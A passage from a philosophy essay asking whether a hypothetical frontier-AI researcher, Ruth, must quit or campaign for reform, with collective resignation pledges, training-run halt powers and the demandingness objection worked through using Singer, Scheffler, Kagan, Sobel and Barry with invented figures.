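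People at companies with a policy on generative AI had more than 14 times the odds of having done this adversarial testing. Smith and colleagues describe them as 14 times more likely to have done it, which overstates the difference. If 3% of people without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean about 30% of people with one did, which is ten times as many. The survey can't show that the policy caused the testing, since a company that cares about safety is likely to have both. Still, it suggests that Ruth might achieve more by getting one written rule adopted than by being conscientious on her own for years.

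Smith and colleagues also found that each group tends to think someone else decides. Earlier research had reported that software engineers see product managers as the people they must convince. The product managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who apply standards set by their superiors, and some assumed that another team had already checked for problems. Sixty-three staff at a large multinational technology firm gave similar answers in interviews in 2020 and 2021. Some thought everybody shared responsibility for the firm's AI systems, while others divided it between teams. One said that when something goes wrong, people panic and start blaming each other.

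None of these people was deciding whether to train a frontier model. Ruth is harder to replace than most product managers and probably has better access to her company's leaders. But she wants to interfere with the company's main business, while most of these people only wanted to check a feature.

### A pledge to leave together

Many employees might be willing to resign as part of a large group but not alone. They could each sign a pledge to leave if a stated number of others do. A lawyer or another trusted outsider would keep the names secret until enough people had signed.

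Suppose Ruth's company has 100 pretraining researchers. Ten of them would leave if at least 10 people left in all, counting themselves. Another 15 would leave if at least 30 did, a further 20 if at least 45 did, and 15 more if at least 70 did. The other 40 would stay whatever happened. If people only watch what their colleagues do, the first ten may resign, but the process then stops, because the next 15 would bring the total only to 25. With a pledge, the lawyer can look for the largest group whose members' conditions would all be met. That group is the first 45 people, who are just enough to meet the condition set by the most cautious among them.

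A joint departure is also harder for the company to absorb. On the earlier replaceability figures, the company would lose the work of about 6.5 researchers if the 45 left at different times and it replaced them as usual. It would lose the work of about 25 if having 45 vacancies at once reduced its chance of filling each one to 50%.

They may not have to leave. Once the lawyer has 45 names, the group can tell the company that they will all resign unless it commissions the audit, and the company may prefer the audit. But some people will sign and then back out. The company might also learn the names and offer the most important signatories a promotion. The pledge therefore ought to state the demand precisely and require a few more signatures than the group needs. It should also have an expiry date. Otherwise Ruth could go on preparing data for years, telling herself that she is ready to leave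 as soon as 44 other people are.

At least one capabilities researcher already reasons conditionally in this way. An Anthropic employee wrote in 2025 that the world's approach to AI is "incredibly reckless" and that a decades-long moratorium on progress would probably be an improvement. The employee still thought that working on capabilities at Anthropic was probably good on balance, because the value of the company's influence outweighed the harm of accelerating AI. But if large fractions of the staff at rival companies felt the same way, the employee wrote, "I would probably quit for decision theory reasons".

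The reasoning seems to be that if many people face the same choice and think about it in the same way, they will probably reach the same answer, so each can decide as though choosing for all of them. They would all prefer that everybody quit. But if the others will carry on regardless, someone who quits just helps them win. The employee doubted that any sizeable group elsewhere was reasoning this way, and so stayed.

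That doubt may be right, but it can also be self-fulfilling. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind may be staying because they assume the same about Anthropic, and none of them can find out while everybody keeps quiet. A pledge open to staff at several companies would let them count instead of guess. If only a dozen people signed, the employee would have a much better reason for staying than before, but that reason would be gone if thousands signed.

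### Who changes whom

Ruth may set out to change the company and find three years later that it has changed her. People tend to overestimate how much they influence others and underestimate how much others influence them. These estimates can't all be right, because any influence one person has is influence on someone else.

A simple model shows how much it matters that a reformer is outnumbered. Suppose Ruth puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and each of her 100 colleagues puts it at 2%. Every month, the estimates of each pair of people move slightly closer together. Ruth closes 3% of the gap between her estimate and her colleagues' because a hundred people are influencing her, while each of them closes only 0.03% of it. After three years, Ruth's estimate has fallen to about 4.7%, and her colleagues' estimates have risen to about 2.05%. Her colleagues have moved as much in total as she has,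 but that movement is divided among a hundred people. If she had focused all her influence on the five who decide about launches, she might have raised their estimates to about 3%.

Real people are less predictable than the model implies, and it leaves out evidence, which is what should change their minds. Ruth might lower her estimate because she has seen good safety results that outsiders haven't. Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff at Anthropic are the most concerned suggests that years inside a company don't always make people complacent.

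But a company can capture someone's judgement without changing her estimate of the risk. She may still believe there is a one in ten chance of disaster but come to see that as a normal thing to believe at work. Her friends are decent people who all believe it too, and they carry on with ordinary life. Each new model is only a bit larger than the last one she accepted. Her shares in the company also give her a financial interest in seeing it that way.

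She can take some precautions. She can live on much less than she earns, so that she can always afford to leave, and keep close friends outside the industry. Before the next project starts, she can write down her estimate, her reasons for it and the evidence that would change her mind, and give a copy to a friend who will ask her about it every six months. If her estimate has dropped and she can't point to any of that evidence, the friend should be suspicious even if she isn't.

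### When dissent helps the company's reputation

Employing researchers known for worrying about AI makes a company look responsible. Hirschman noticed a similar problem in the American government during the Vietnam War. Officials who doubted the war were allowed to say so in meetings, and each became known as the resident sceptic. President Johnson is said to have greeted one of them, "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." The role eased the sceptics' consciences, but it also let their colleagues predict what they would say and discount it in advance.

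In the online discussion where the DeepMind researcher predicted so few signatures, another participant said that safety researchers often appear on podcasts to talk about promising techniques. If they believe the race is insane but never say so, listeners may conclude that the scientists have things under control. The participant thought a researcher should leave a company that would bar her from speaking publicly just for saying she would rather everyone stopped.

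The DeepMind researcher replied that any large company would dislike such remarks, so its dislike is weak evidence of how safe it is. He thought an internal memo would probably persuade more colleagues with less risk to the writer's influence. That is a fair point about tactics, and the critic agreed that changing minds inside the company might matter more than public statements by people nobody has heard of. But an internal memo doesn't help the listeners, who are being asked to trust the company partly because people like him work there.

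Ruth can judge her own case by comparing what the company gains from her dissent with what it gives up because of it. If it mentions her in recruitment talks but has never changed a plan on her advice, it probably gains more than it gives up. She could withdraw her name from its publicity or start saying in public what she says in meetings. If the company then tries to silence her, that suggests it didn't value her criticism much.

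### The power to stop a training run

A company may listen to Ruth and still give no one in her position the power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is common in the industry. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the system in time to make a difference, with those people held accountable if they fail to. By this definition, someone who can only recommend a delay has no control.

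Other industries let individual workers stop an operation. Before a rocket launch, the controller asks each station in turn whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. On a Toyota production line, any worker may pull a cord that stops the whole factory, and nobody may punish her for it. A training run is much easier to halt than a rocket launch because the company can save the model's state and resume later. The main obstacle is the cost of idle chips and lost time.

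So Ruth could ask for specific changes rather than a greater emphasis on safety. The company could name a person outside the research division who can halt a run, publish what would trigger a halt, and let any employee call for a short pause while that person looks into a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company can begin on its own by publishing who holds each power, since this reveals nothing about its technology and doesn't require it to slow down.

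The chief executive could overrule or replace the person named, but a published arrangement would at least make that visible. The staff can also back the arrangement with the threat that worked in 2023, although this threat will become weaker as AI agents take over more of the research.

### Deciding in advance when to stop trying

Ruth ought to decide now what would count as failure, because people who stay find it increasingly hard to admit that they should leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies for answers that include a named person, a date, a number and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested. She can hold her own campaign to much the same standard. The dates and numbers below are only examples.

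| What Ruth asks for | Deadline | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| A named person who can halt a training run | Three months | The company names a committee, or nobody |
| An outside audit of the next model | Before training starts | Training starts without one |
| Written answers to safety objections | One year | Nobody answers, or ten serious objections change no decision |
| Proof that the power to halt works | One year | Nobody has used it, and the company refuses to test it |
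| Freedom to state her own estimate of the risk in public | At once | The company punishes her or a colleague for doing so |
| Support from other staff | Six months | Fewer than 20 of the 100 researchers sign a conditional pledge |

Some of these failures are worse than others. If only 15 people sign the pledge, Ruth may just need a better demand. If the company trains the model without an audit after promising her one, she has little reason to believe its next promise.

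Repeated failure should also change her view of the company, and by more than people usually allow. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the company can be reformed. If it can, each serious proposal has a 30% chance of success, and if it can't, the chance is 2%. After five proposals have failed, the probability that the company can be reformed is down to about 16%, and her sixth proposal has only about a 6% chance of succeeding. If her first proposal had succeeded, the probability would have risen to 94%. But she should count only proposals that would require the company to spend money or time, because even a company that can't be reformed will agree to something as minor as a reading group.

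She also has to decide what she will do when a test fails. A resolution to "reconsider" is too easy to satisfy. She could write a resignation letter dated for the week the training run is due to start and leave it with the friend who checks her estimates, who would return it only after seeing proof of the audit. To extend a deadline, she should have to persuade that friend, who should preferably own no shares in the company and never have worked there.

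## The demandingness objection

Suppose the company starts the training run without an audit, and Ruth's friend posts Ruth's resignation letter. Ruth gives up her salary and the shares she has not yet earned, and most of her friends still work for the company. If Young is right, Ruth must then spend part of the next few years helping to change the industry. She might well think that morality cannot require this much of anyone.

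The demandingness objection turns her complaint into an argument.

1. Leaving, and then working for reform, would cost Ruth a great deal.
2. Morality does not require costs that large for this kind of end.
3. So Ruth has no duty to do these things, or only a duty to do less.

Morality sometimes requires large sacrifices, and Premise 2 has to be compatible with that. If Ruth could keep her house only by framing a neighbour for a crime, she would have to give up the house. Anyone who uses the objection therefore has to explain why she may refuse an equally large sacrifice that would make a catastrophe less likely.

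### Three versions of the objection

The cost might *defeat* the duty. If leaving would ruin Ruth's family, she does nothing wrong by staying, and leaving would be supererogatory.

The hardship of leaving might instead only *excuse* Ruth for staying. A witness who lies in court because a gang has threatened his children wrongs the person he accuses, but few of us would blame him. If Ruth has only an excuse, the people she endangers still have a complaint against her, and she owes them something in return, such as a warning. If the hardship removes her duty to leave, she hasn't wronged them by staying.

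The cost might also show that the moral theory behind the duty is false. Philosophers have mostly used this version of the objection against consequentialism. In *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel gives the example of Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery and went back between 13 and 19 times to rescue between 70 and 300 people, risking her life on every journey. She could probably have made one more trip. The usual form of consequentialism holds that an act is wrong unless it produces the best available outcome. This implies that even Tubman acted wrongly whenever she could have done more, and it is hard to believe a theory that implies she was selfish.

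Some consequentialists reply that Tubman did wrong in such cases but that nobody should blame her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, critics say this misses their point, because they think that people are *permitted* to do less than the most good, not just that nobody should blame them for it.

Refuting consequentialism would remove one reason for thinking that Ruth must leave, but it wouldn't help her much, because neither the accounts of complicity discussed earlier nor Young's argument assumes that we must always do the most good. A theory could also require too much of Tubman and still be right about Ruth, who has done far less and has far more to live on. To justify staying, Ruth has to show that leaving is too much to require of her in particular.

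### Singer and the drowning child

The modern debate owes much to Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written while nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. If you pass a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you should wade in, even though your clothes will get muddy. Singer thinks distance makes no moral difference, so you should also give money to save a refugee ten thousand miles away. He says it is wrong not to make such gifts, which most people regard as charity.

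After you save one refugee there is another to save, so the principle requires you to keep giving until a further gift would hurt you about as much as it would help someone else. Singer accepts that, as things are, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering. He knows that few people will do this, but he thinks it would hardly be honest to treat our reluctance as evidence that we have no such duty.

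He also offers a weaker principle, under which we must prevent something very bad only if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. This principle requires us to save the child drowning in the pond, but it doesn't settle whether Ruth must leave, because her children's security and the work she has trained for are surely morally significant. They count for much less under the stronger principle, because a salary isn't comparable in importance to a real reduction in the chance that everyone dies. Even the stronger principle requires her to leave only if leaving would do more good than staying, so she still has to consider who would replace her.

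### Giving one's own life extra weight

Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, first published in 1982, defends a position between Singer's and complete selfishness. He proposes a limited permission to favour oneself, which he calls an "agent-centred prerogative". People care about their own projects far more than an impartial observer would, and Scheffler thinks a moral theory can reflect this by letting them give their own interests extra weight. He rejects the cruder idea of a protected zone, in which people would have to do the most good half the time and could do anything they liked for the rest, because it would allow a torturer to spend his free half torturing.

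Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), finds Scheffler's own formula garbled and restates it. You may choose what is better for you, even if it is worse overall, as long as

loss to others ≤ M × gain to you

where M is the number of times more heavily you may count your own interests. If M is 1, you have to be impartial. If M has no limit, you may be an egoist. You never have to use the extra weight, so you may still make the sacrifice if you want to.

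We can apply this to Ruth with invented figures. Suppose leaving would be as bad for her as losing five years of healthy life, which is probably an exaggeration. On one of the earlier estimates, her leaving would prevent 1,160 expected deaths. If each death would deprive someone of 40 years, that is 46,400 years of life, and Ruth may stay only if M is at least 9,280. With M at 100, she may stay only if leaving would prevent no more than 12.5 expected deaths, which means lowering the chance of extinction by about 1.6 in a billion. So a generous permission protects her only if her effect on the risk is minute. Nobody can measure an effect that small, but Ruth can hardly assume hers is negligible if she claims to be crucial to the project when she asks for more pay.

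### Kagan's attack on the permission

Kagan's main objection is that a permission like Scheffler's allows too much. Most people think you needn't spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If M is large enough to let you keep the money, it is also large enough to let you kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000, because the formula compares only the sizes of the gain and the loss. Scheffler could avoid this by adding a rule against doing harm, but he rejects such rules.

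Most defenders of the permission would accept the rule. They would then have to decide whether Ruth's data work breaks it. This matters because people usually hold those who contribute to a harm to a stricter standard than those who only fail to prevent it.

Kagan also thinks Scheffler never explains why we should have the permission at all. People do care more about their own projects, but it doesn't follow that they may favour them. If it did, any strong enough desire would justify acting on it. In *The limits of morality*, Kagan (1989) argues that a defence of such permissions has to appeal to what people must sacrifice to act morally, and he rejects the versions of that appeal he considers.

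This is less damaging than it sounds, because Kagan assumes that the permission needs a deeper justification. Many people are surer that they may keep both kidneys than of any theory that could explain why. Others have tried to explain it anyway, suggesting that your time, money and body wouldn't really be yours if you had to give them up whenever someone else would benefit slightly more.

But our sense of what is too much may be unreliable. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, argues that the causes of such intuitions make them untrustworthy. Ruth has a particular reason to distrust hers, because leaving would be a sacrifice for her and her colleagues, and for nearly everyone they discuss it with at work.

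### The people who pay if nobody leaves

In a different reply, David Sobel asks why we should consider only the burden on the person who has the duty. In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), he imagines that Joe has two healthy kidneys and Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Joe could live a decent but reduced life with one kidney. People say a theory demands too much of Joe if it makes him give up a kidney, but they don't say it demands too much of Sally if it lets him refuse and she dies.

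Sobel concludes that people can't be objecting to the size of the burden, since Sally's is larger. They must already believe that a burden matters more when morality requires someone to bear it than when morality allows it to fall on someone else. That belief may be true, but consequentialists deny it, so the objection can't be an independent reason to reject consequentialism. *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016), a blog post that follows Sobel, adds that so-called moderate views of beneficence are extremely burdensome for the people who are worst off.

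Saying that consequentialism never gives people a rest doesn't help the objection either, because people who need help and don't get it have no rest from their problems.

The Stanford Encyclopedia disagrees with Sobel. It says that calling a duty demanding is a remark about the person who has it, so only the costs to that person are relevant. This may be right as an account of what "demanding" means, but Sobel can reply that we still need to know why these costs should matter more than anybody else's.

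The people exposed to AI risk are in some ways like Sally. A garment worker in the Philippines has no shares in Ruth's company and never agreed to its plans, yet she will die if its model kills everyone. If Ruth says that resigning would be too great a sacrifice, the worker can fairly ask why only Ruth's losses count.

Ruth's case differs from Joe's because her staying only very slightly raises each person's risk of death, whereas Joe's refusal kills Sally. If 1,160 expected deaths are spread over eight billion people, the extra risk to each is about one in seven million. Hardly anyone would give up a career to avoid a risk that small to themselves. Some philosophers think we should compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. On that view, Ruth's complaint about having to leave is much stronger than any single person's complaint about her staying.

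But this ignores what her colleagues are doing. Suppose all capabilities researchers give themselves the same permission to stay, and together they impose the one in ten chance of catastrophe that Ruth fears. Everyone on Earth then faces a serious danger that almost anyone would change jobs to avoid. If we are choosing a rule for the whole profession, the garment worker's complaint is stronger than Ruth's even when we compare them one at a time. It is less clear that this obliges Ruth to leave on her own when most of her colleagues will stay, so comparing rules supports the joint pledge described earlier better than it supports a solitary resignation.

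So Sobel's reply shows that what Ruth would lose by leaving isn't enough by itself to justify staying, though it doesn't prove that she must leave. To justify staying, she also needs a reason to give her losses priority over other people's.

He also suggests that people who make the objection may be confusing what morality requires with what a person has most reason to do, all things considered, including her own interests. Morality might require Ruth to leave even if it made sense overall for her to stay. That may describe how many researchers feel, but it doesn't justify them morally, because staying would still be wrong.

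### What a departure costs

The financial costs are certainly large. Visa filings from 2025 showed that OpenAI paid many of its technical staff base salaries of between about $200,000 and $530,000. The Wall Street Journal reported late that year that the company's share awards averaged around $1.5 million per employee. Pay varies widely within a company, and the famous offers worth tens of millions of dollars went to very few people.

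Much of a researcher's pay is in shares that *vest*, or become hers, gradually. If Ruth receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years and leaves after two and a half, she keeps $2.5 million and loses $1.5 million. The value of the shares she keeps can change a lot before she can sell them, because staff at a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. Coxon lost only unvested shares.

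Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its lifelong promise not to criticise the company. By refusing, he risked losing vested shares that he estimated made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox reported in May that the agreement also forbade departing staff to mention that it existed. OpenAI then said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. Sam Altman said the company had never taken vested shares back.

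The threat made speaking out expensive, but someone who signed and left quietly could keep everything that had vested. The agreement would therefore have cost Ruth nothing if her only duty was to stop contributing, but a great deal if she also had a duty to warn.

Some researchers worry more about their visa than about money. A foreigner with an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another employer to sponsor him, change status or leave the country. If his spouse and children have visas that depend on his, they face the same deadline. He may start a new job as soon as the new employer files the paperwork, but he can't live on occasional paid work for people who haven't sponsored him. Campaigning full time is therefore much harder for him than for a citizen with savings.

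Other losses are harder to measure in money. A pretraining specialist who won't work for a frontier company has ruled out most of the employers who want her skills. She may lose touch with colleagues who were her closest friends, or they may take her departure as an accusation. If she has wanted to build intelligent machines since she was a student, leaving may feel like giving up the main purpose of her life. Williams's argument about integrity explains why such a loss matters, but it is a weaker reason to continue a project that the researcher herself believes may kill everyone.

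Not every loss should count equally against the duty. Otherwise a company could release Ruth from her duty by doubling her shares, since she would then have more to lose. An employer shouldn't be able to make staying right by increasing what an employee would lose by leaving. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), a Cambridge course, has a section on pressure at work that includes the threat of dismissal and the question "What's your price?" It is more sensible to consider how well Ruth could live after leaving than how much the company would have paid her to stay.

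### Two researchers who leave

Suppose that Ruth and Mateo, two researchers at the same company, resign on the same day. Ruth has earned a senior researcher's pay for five years. Mateo is a junior researcher in the United States on an H-1B visa, with two small children and a partner who can't work there. Ruth soon finds a job at an outside safety group. Mateo can't find a sponsor in time, so he takes his family home and, after six months without pay, gets a job there at $120,000 a year. The figures in this example are invented and leave out tax.

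| | Ruth | Mateo |
|---|---|---|
| Salary before leaving | $600,000 | $250,000 |
| Earnings in the following year | $250,000 | $60,000 |
| Unvested shares lost | $6,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of moving | None | $30,000 |
| **Total loss in the first year** | **$6,350,000** | **$520,000** |
| Savings before leaving | $9,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Household spending in the following year | $200,000 | $110,000 |
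| **Savings a year later** | **$9,050,000** | **$40,000 in debt** |

Ruth loses twelve times as much as Mateo, but a year later she still has enough to live on for 45 years without working. Mateo is in debt, and his children have had to move to another country. Ruth has a much stronger objection than Mateo if we measure the sacrifice by the amount lost, but she has almost none, and he has a serious one, if we measure it by what remains.

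What a person has left is the better measure of a sacrifice, because we care about sacrifices mainly for their effect on people's lives. The last six million dollars would have changed Ruth's life much less than a steady salary changes Mateo's. Her loss isn't trivial, because she could have given the money away or left it to her children. But someone with nine million dollars can't plausibly claim that a duty to give up another six million would ruin her.

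Even for Mateo, the hardship of leaving probably defeats only a duty to resign at once. He can look for another sponsor while he still has a job, ask to move to work that makes models safer, and leave when he can do so without harming his family. Because he goes on contributing until then, he should apply for jobs, not just tell himself he will leave one day. Refusing tasks in the meantime is riskier for him than for Ruth, since dismissal would start the same 60 days.

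Other people can also weaken the objection. A fund that lent Mateo $100,000 and paid for an immigration lawyer would remove much of the hardship, though it wouldn't replace his shares. Campaigners who want researchers to leave might have more success by raising such a fund than by telling people like Mateo that they are complicit.

### Leaving once and working for reform indefinitely

Ruth only has to resign once. She will earn less for years afterwards, but she can estimate that loss beforehand. The responsibility to reform the industry has no obvious end. After she writes to one legislator, there is another to persuade, and if a law passes, the companies may lobby to repeal it. These tasks could take up the rest of her life, even though each might take only an afternoon.

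Singer's argument has the same problem. In his example, you rescue one child and go home. If there were a long row of ponds with a child drowning in each, every rescue would still require only a small sacrifice compared with a life, but if you had to make them all, you would never do anything else. A permission with a fixed M doesn't solve this, because if each rescue does more than M times as much good as you sacrifice, so do a thousand rescues taken together.

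One answer is to limit the total sacrifice that morality can require over a lifetime. But then someone who had reached the limit would be allowed to let a child drown to save a dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a better approach, in which the more you have already given up, the more others must gain relative to your loss before you are required to help. Suppose Ruth must at first help whenever others would gain ten times what she would lose. After years of campaigning, that might rise to a hundred times. She could then stop going to weekly meetings, but she would still have to give up an afternoon if a legislator needed something explained that only she could explain.

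The same approach requires more of people who have given up little. Someone who has gained a great deal from capabilities work and done nothing about the danger has a weaker claim to be excused from further sacrifice than someone who has campaigned for years.

Liam Murphy limits the duty differently. He thinks each of us must do only as much as we would have to if everyone did their part. Suppose that 1,000 former researchers could secure a good law by giving 100 hours each, but only 50 of them help. On Murphy's view, Ruth owes 100 hours, not the 2,000 that each of the 50 would have to give to do all the work. Singer had considered a similar argument, that nobody need give more than £5 if £5 from everyone would be enough. He replied that £5 each isn't enough when other people don't give.

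Murphy is right that the others are treating Ruth unfairly. But his rule is sometimes too lenient. If two people could save a third person for $10 each and one refused, surely the other should pay the full $20. Ruth should likewise do somewhat more than her share if a little extra work would make a big difference, but she needn't make up for 950 people who do nothing.

The objection is therefore much stronger against an unlimited duty to work for reform than against a duty to leave. It doesn't free Ruth from doing the fair share Young would ask of her, but it gives her a reason to set an amount, such as a day a week for three years, and spend the rest of her time as she likes unless something exceptional happens.

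Young may be right that leaving capabilities work doesn't discharge a researcher's responsibility, but a large sacrifice in leaving can still reduce how much more anyone may ask of them. For a researcher who lost their home and savings, it may be enough to sign a public letter and answer questions when asked. A researcher who lost little can do a lot more.

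## Whether the objection excuses people who contribute to the risk

The usual examples in the debate about demandingness involve people who could help a stranger but did nothing to put the stranger in danger. Ruth's position is different if her work adds to the danger, because most people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them.

In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, the philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland illustrate this common view with a driver, Sue. She may not run over and maim a pedestrian, even if that is the only way to avoid losing her own hand. But if she would lose a hand by helping a pedestrian escape someone else's accident, most people would say she needn't help, or at least has a very good excuse for not helping. The objection therefore gives Ruth a much stronger defense if she only fails to help people by staying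 than if she harms them.

### Which side capabilities work falls on

Barry and Øverland think that enabling harm falls between doing harm and allowing it. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) imagines a boulder rolling towards Victor, who is trapped on a slope. Someone who pushed the boulder does harm. Bob *enables* harm if he drives away a parked car that would have stopped the boulder. A hiker who sees the boulder and doesn't shout a warning only allows harm. A country that sells weapons to a dictator who terrorises his people enables harm, as Bob does.

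Barry thinks enabling harm is closer to doing it than to allowing it. Victor would have been fine if Bob had never turned up, but he would have died even if the hiker had stayed at home. Victor therefore has a complaint against Bob that he doesn't have against the hiker.

Ruth's data work differs from the hiker's silence. If a model she helped to train kills people, we might regard the model as a faulty machine, and Ruth as one of the people who did harm by building it. Or we might say that the harm came from the company's decision to use the model, and that Ruth enabled the harm by giving the company the means. Either way she contributed to it, so she needs a better excuse for staying than a bystander would.

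But if Ruth had never turned up, Sam would have prepared the data, so by Barry's test she may owe less than a contributor whom nobody could replace.

The common view also treats the two parts of what Ruth may owe differently. Personal sacrifice is a poor excuse for continuing the data work, because by doing it she contributes to harm. It is a better excuse for campaigning less for a safety law, because campaigning helps to prevent harm rather than ending her own contribution to it. Even with campaigning, as with her duty to warn, she isn't quite a bystander.

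### When avoiding harm becomes as hard as helping

The philosopher Judith Lichtenberg accepts that someone who has pushed a child into a pond has more reason than a passer-by to rescue the child, but she thinks people exaggerate the difference between duties not to harm and duties to help. In *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”* (2010), she suggests that duties not to harm seem strict and widely acceptable partly because they used to be easy to obey, since most people can get through a day without killing or robbing anyone.

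It is much harder to get through a day without adding to climate change or buying something made by exploited workers. Eight-year-olds may have knotted your rug, and the metal in your phone may have helped fund a war in the Congo. Lichtenberg calls these the "New Harms". Each person's act adds a little to a large harm that no single act causes. To avoid them all, you would have to investigate almost everything you buy and change many of your habits, which could interfere with your life as much as any duty to give to charity.

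She concludes that the burden a duty places on us should matter equally for our duty to help and our duty not to harm, so it can limit both or neither.

The rich uncle in Kagan's argument looks like a counterexample, since you may not kill him to save $10,000, however much you need the money. Lichtenberg discusses a similar case and replies that murder may be a misleading model. People feel revulsion at violence close to them but not at the distant effects of what they buy. Even with violent crimes, we allow threats to reduce a person's guilt. She thinks accident law may be a better guide, and cites a rule that the American judge Learned Hand devised. A person who failed to take a precaution is liable for the resulting damage only if

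B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is how bad the harm would be.

Using the invented figures from earlier, leaving would cost Ruth $6.35 million in the first year and prevent 1,160 expected deaths. The burden is smaller than the expected harm if a life is worth more than about $5,500. American government agencies typically use a value above $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million a life, Ruth should leave if leaving lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 13 billion. Like Scheffler's permission, this rule excuses her from leaving only if her effect on the risk is tiny.

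Capabilities work also differs from the New Harms. Lichtenberg compares shoppers with Williams's chemist, George, and finds George more responsible, because he would be one of at most a few thousand people developing the weapons, whereas millions buy the clothes. Ruth is much more like George. She doesn't need to investigate a supply chain to learn what she is contributing to, and she can stop by changing jobs. Lichtenberg's argument better excuses a dentist who can't tell which of the programs in her surgery run on a frontier model.

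Lichtenberg thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that duties not to harm are weak, because we could prevent so much suffering. She proposes that each of us should do a fair share of both avoiding harm and helping. An American, for instance, might cut her carbon emissions to a level that would be sustainable if every American did the same.

Whether Ruth can claim a similar allowance depends on the kind of harm her work contributes to. Lichtenberg distinguishes harms like climate change, where one person's fuel use would do no damage if others burned little, from practices like exploitation, which are wrong whatever anyone else does. If the industry's only problem is that it is moving twice as fast as it safely could, Ruth might argue that she may work half-time. But she believes that her company's next model would itself put everyone in grave danger without their consent. If she is right,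 building it is wrong even if every other company stops, and she may not do even a small share of the work. The allowance makes more sense for someone whose research makes ordinary models slightly cheaper to run.

### How much a contributor must bear

In *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), Barry and Øverland distinguish the most that someone must be willing to sacrifice for a purpose (the *required cost*) from the sacrifice it would actually take (the *necessary cost*). A person has to achieve the purpose only if the necessary cost is no greater than the required cost. Suppose Ruth must be willing to lose up to $1 million to stop contributing to the risk. She has to leave if it would cost her $800,000, but not if it would cost her $2 million.

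How much a researcher must sacrifice depends on how she is connected to the harm. On one view, someone who could only help prevent the harm must make a moderate sacrifice, and someone who does or enables harm must make a larger one. People who know that their contribution makes no difference must sacrifice less than other contributors, but still significantly more than people who had nothing to do with the harm.

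Barry illustrates this middle position with ten people who separately put waste into a river and poison Sally, who lives downstream. Any five loads would have killed her. One of the ten, Susan, knows that enough of the others will add their waste to kill Sally anyway. Barry thinks Susan may add hers if that is the only way to save two other innocent people. But if Sally's death depended on Susan's waste, he thinks Susan would have to hold it back, even though the two others would then die.

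So a contribution that makes no difference is easier to justify, but Susan still can't pollute the river just to avoid a trip to the town dump. Barry is less sure about a case where Susan would otherwise lose her job. She might be justified in adding her waste, but even then she would owe compensation for Sally's death.

A sceptic would say that Susan does nothing wrong in any of these cases, because Sally dies whatever Susan does. Barry and Øverland don't claim to refute this. But suppose a rescuer could save Sally by a method that would cost each polluter a lot of money. It seems fair to make the polluters bear much more of the cost than a passer-by, and the sceptic has trouble explaining why.

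### Ruth and Mateo

Ruth is a central contributor, because her company has nobody else as good at choosing training data. Some of the danger depends on her, so she must accept more than a moderate loss. Her main loss would be $6 million in unvested shares, and she would still have $9 million in savings.

The kind of asset matters too. In a case Barry discusses, Bob has put most of his retirement savings into an expensive sports car. He can save a child from a runaway trolley only by diverting it into the car. Barry thinks Bob must do so, partly because he chose to keep his savings in something he exposed to undue risk. By contrast, Bob wouldn't have to empty his bank account to pay for an operation for a neighbour's child if he knew that nobody would compensate him.

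Ruth's shares are more like the car. She has tied much of her wealth to a company she thinks may have to stop its main project, and she can hardly expect the people that project endangers to protect her investment. This reply is weaker for shares she accepted only because the company wouldn't pay her in cash.

Mateo, the junior researcher on an H-1B visa, is a marginal contributor if equally good candidates are waiting to take his job. He is more like Ali, another character in the debate over Barry and Øverland's book. Ali is fleeing Aleppo with all his possessions in his car, and he too could save a child by sacrificing the car. Barry thinks we could take Ali's car to save the child only if we were prepared to compensate him. Like Ali, Mateo hasn't gambled with his family's security, so people who want him to leave at once should help pay for it.

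Mateo still owes more than a bystander. He should accept lower pay and the trouble of looking for another job, and shouldn't volunteer for work that makes the next model more powerful. If his family's situation justifies his staying for a few months, he may also owe something to the people he helps to endanger, as Susan does. He can't compensate them after an extinction, so he would have to do it beforehand. He could give part of his salary to an outside safety group, or spend some evenings helping colleagues organise.

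He probably won't know how replaceable he is. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that his work makes a difference, and that if it does, it adds one in ten million to the chance of extinction. His work would then cause 80 expected deaths. Leaving would cost him $520,000, or $6,500 for each expected death prevented, far less than the $10 million that the government agencies use as the value of preventing one death.

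Barry (2005), in *Applying the contribution principle*, argues against waiting for proof in cases of severe deprivation. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is very bad. When people are in desperate need, he thinks we should err in their favour, so even those who merely suspect they contributed substantially must do something about it. The victims of a future catastrophe aren't yet in need, but the argument seems to extend to them. Still, it would be harsh to make Mateo leave the country on a suspicion. A reasonable compromise is that he must take the easy steps straight away, such as asking how quickly the company fills posts like his, and make larger sacrifices as the evidence grows.

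Waiting can also increase what a person owes. Barry and Øverland (2014), in *The Implications of Failing to Assist*, argue that if you fail to help someone, you may have to sacrifice much more to help the same person later. The same should be true of someone who fails to stop contributing to the risk. If Ruth could have left two years ago and lost $1 million, but stayed because she wanted more shares, she can't now complain that leaving would cost her six times as much.

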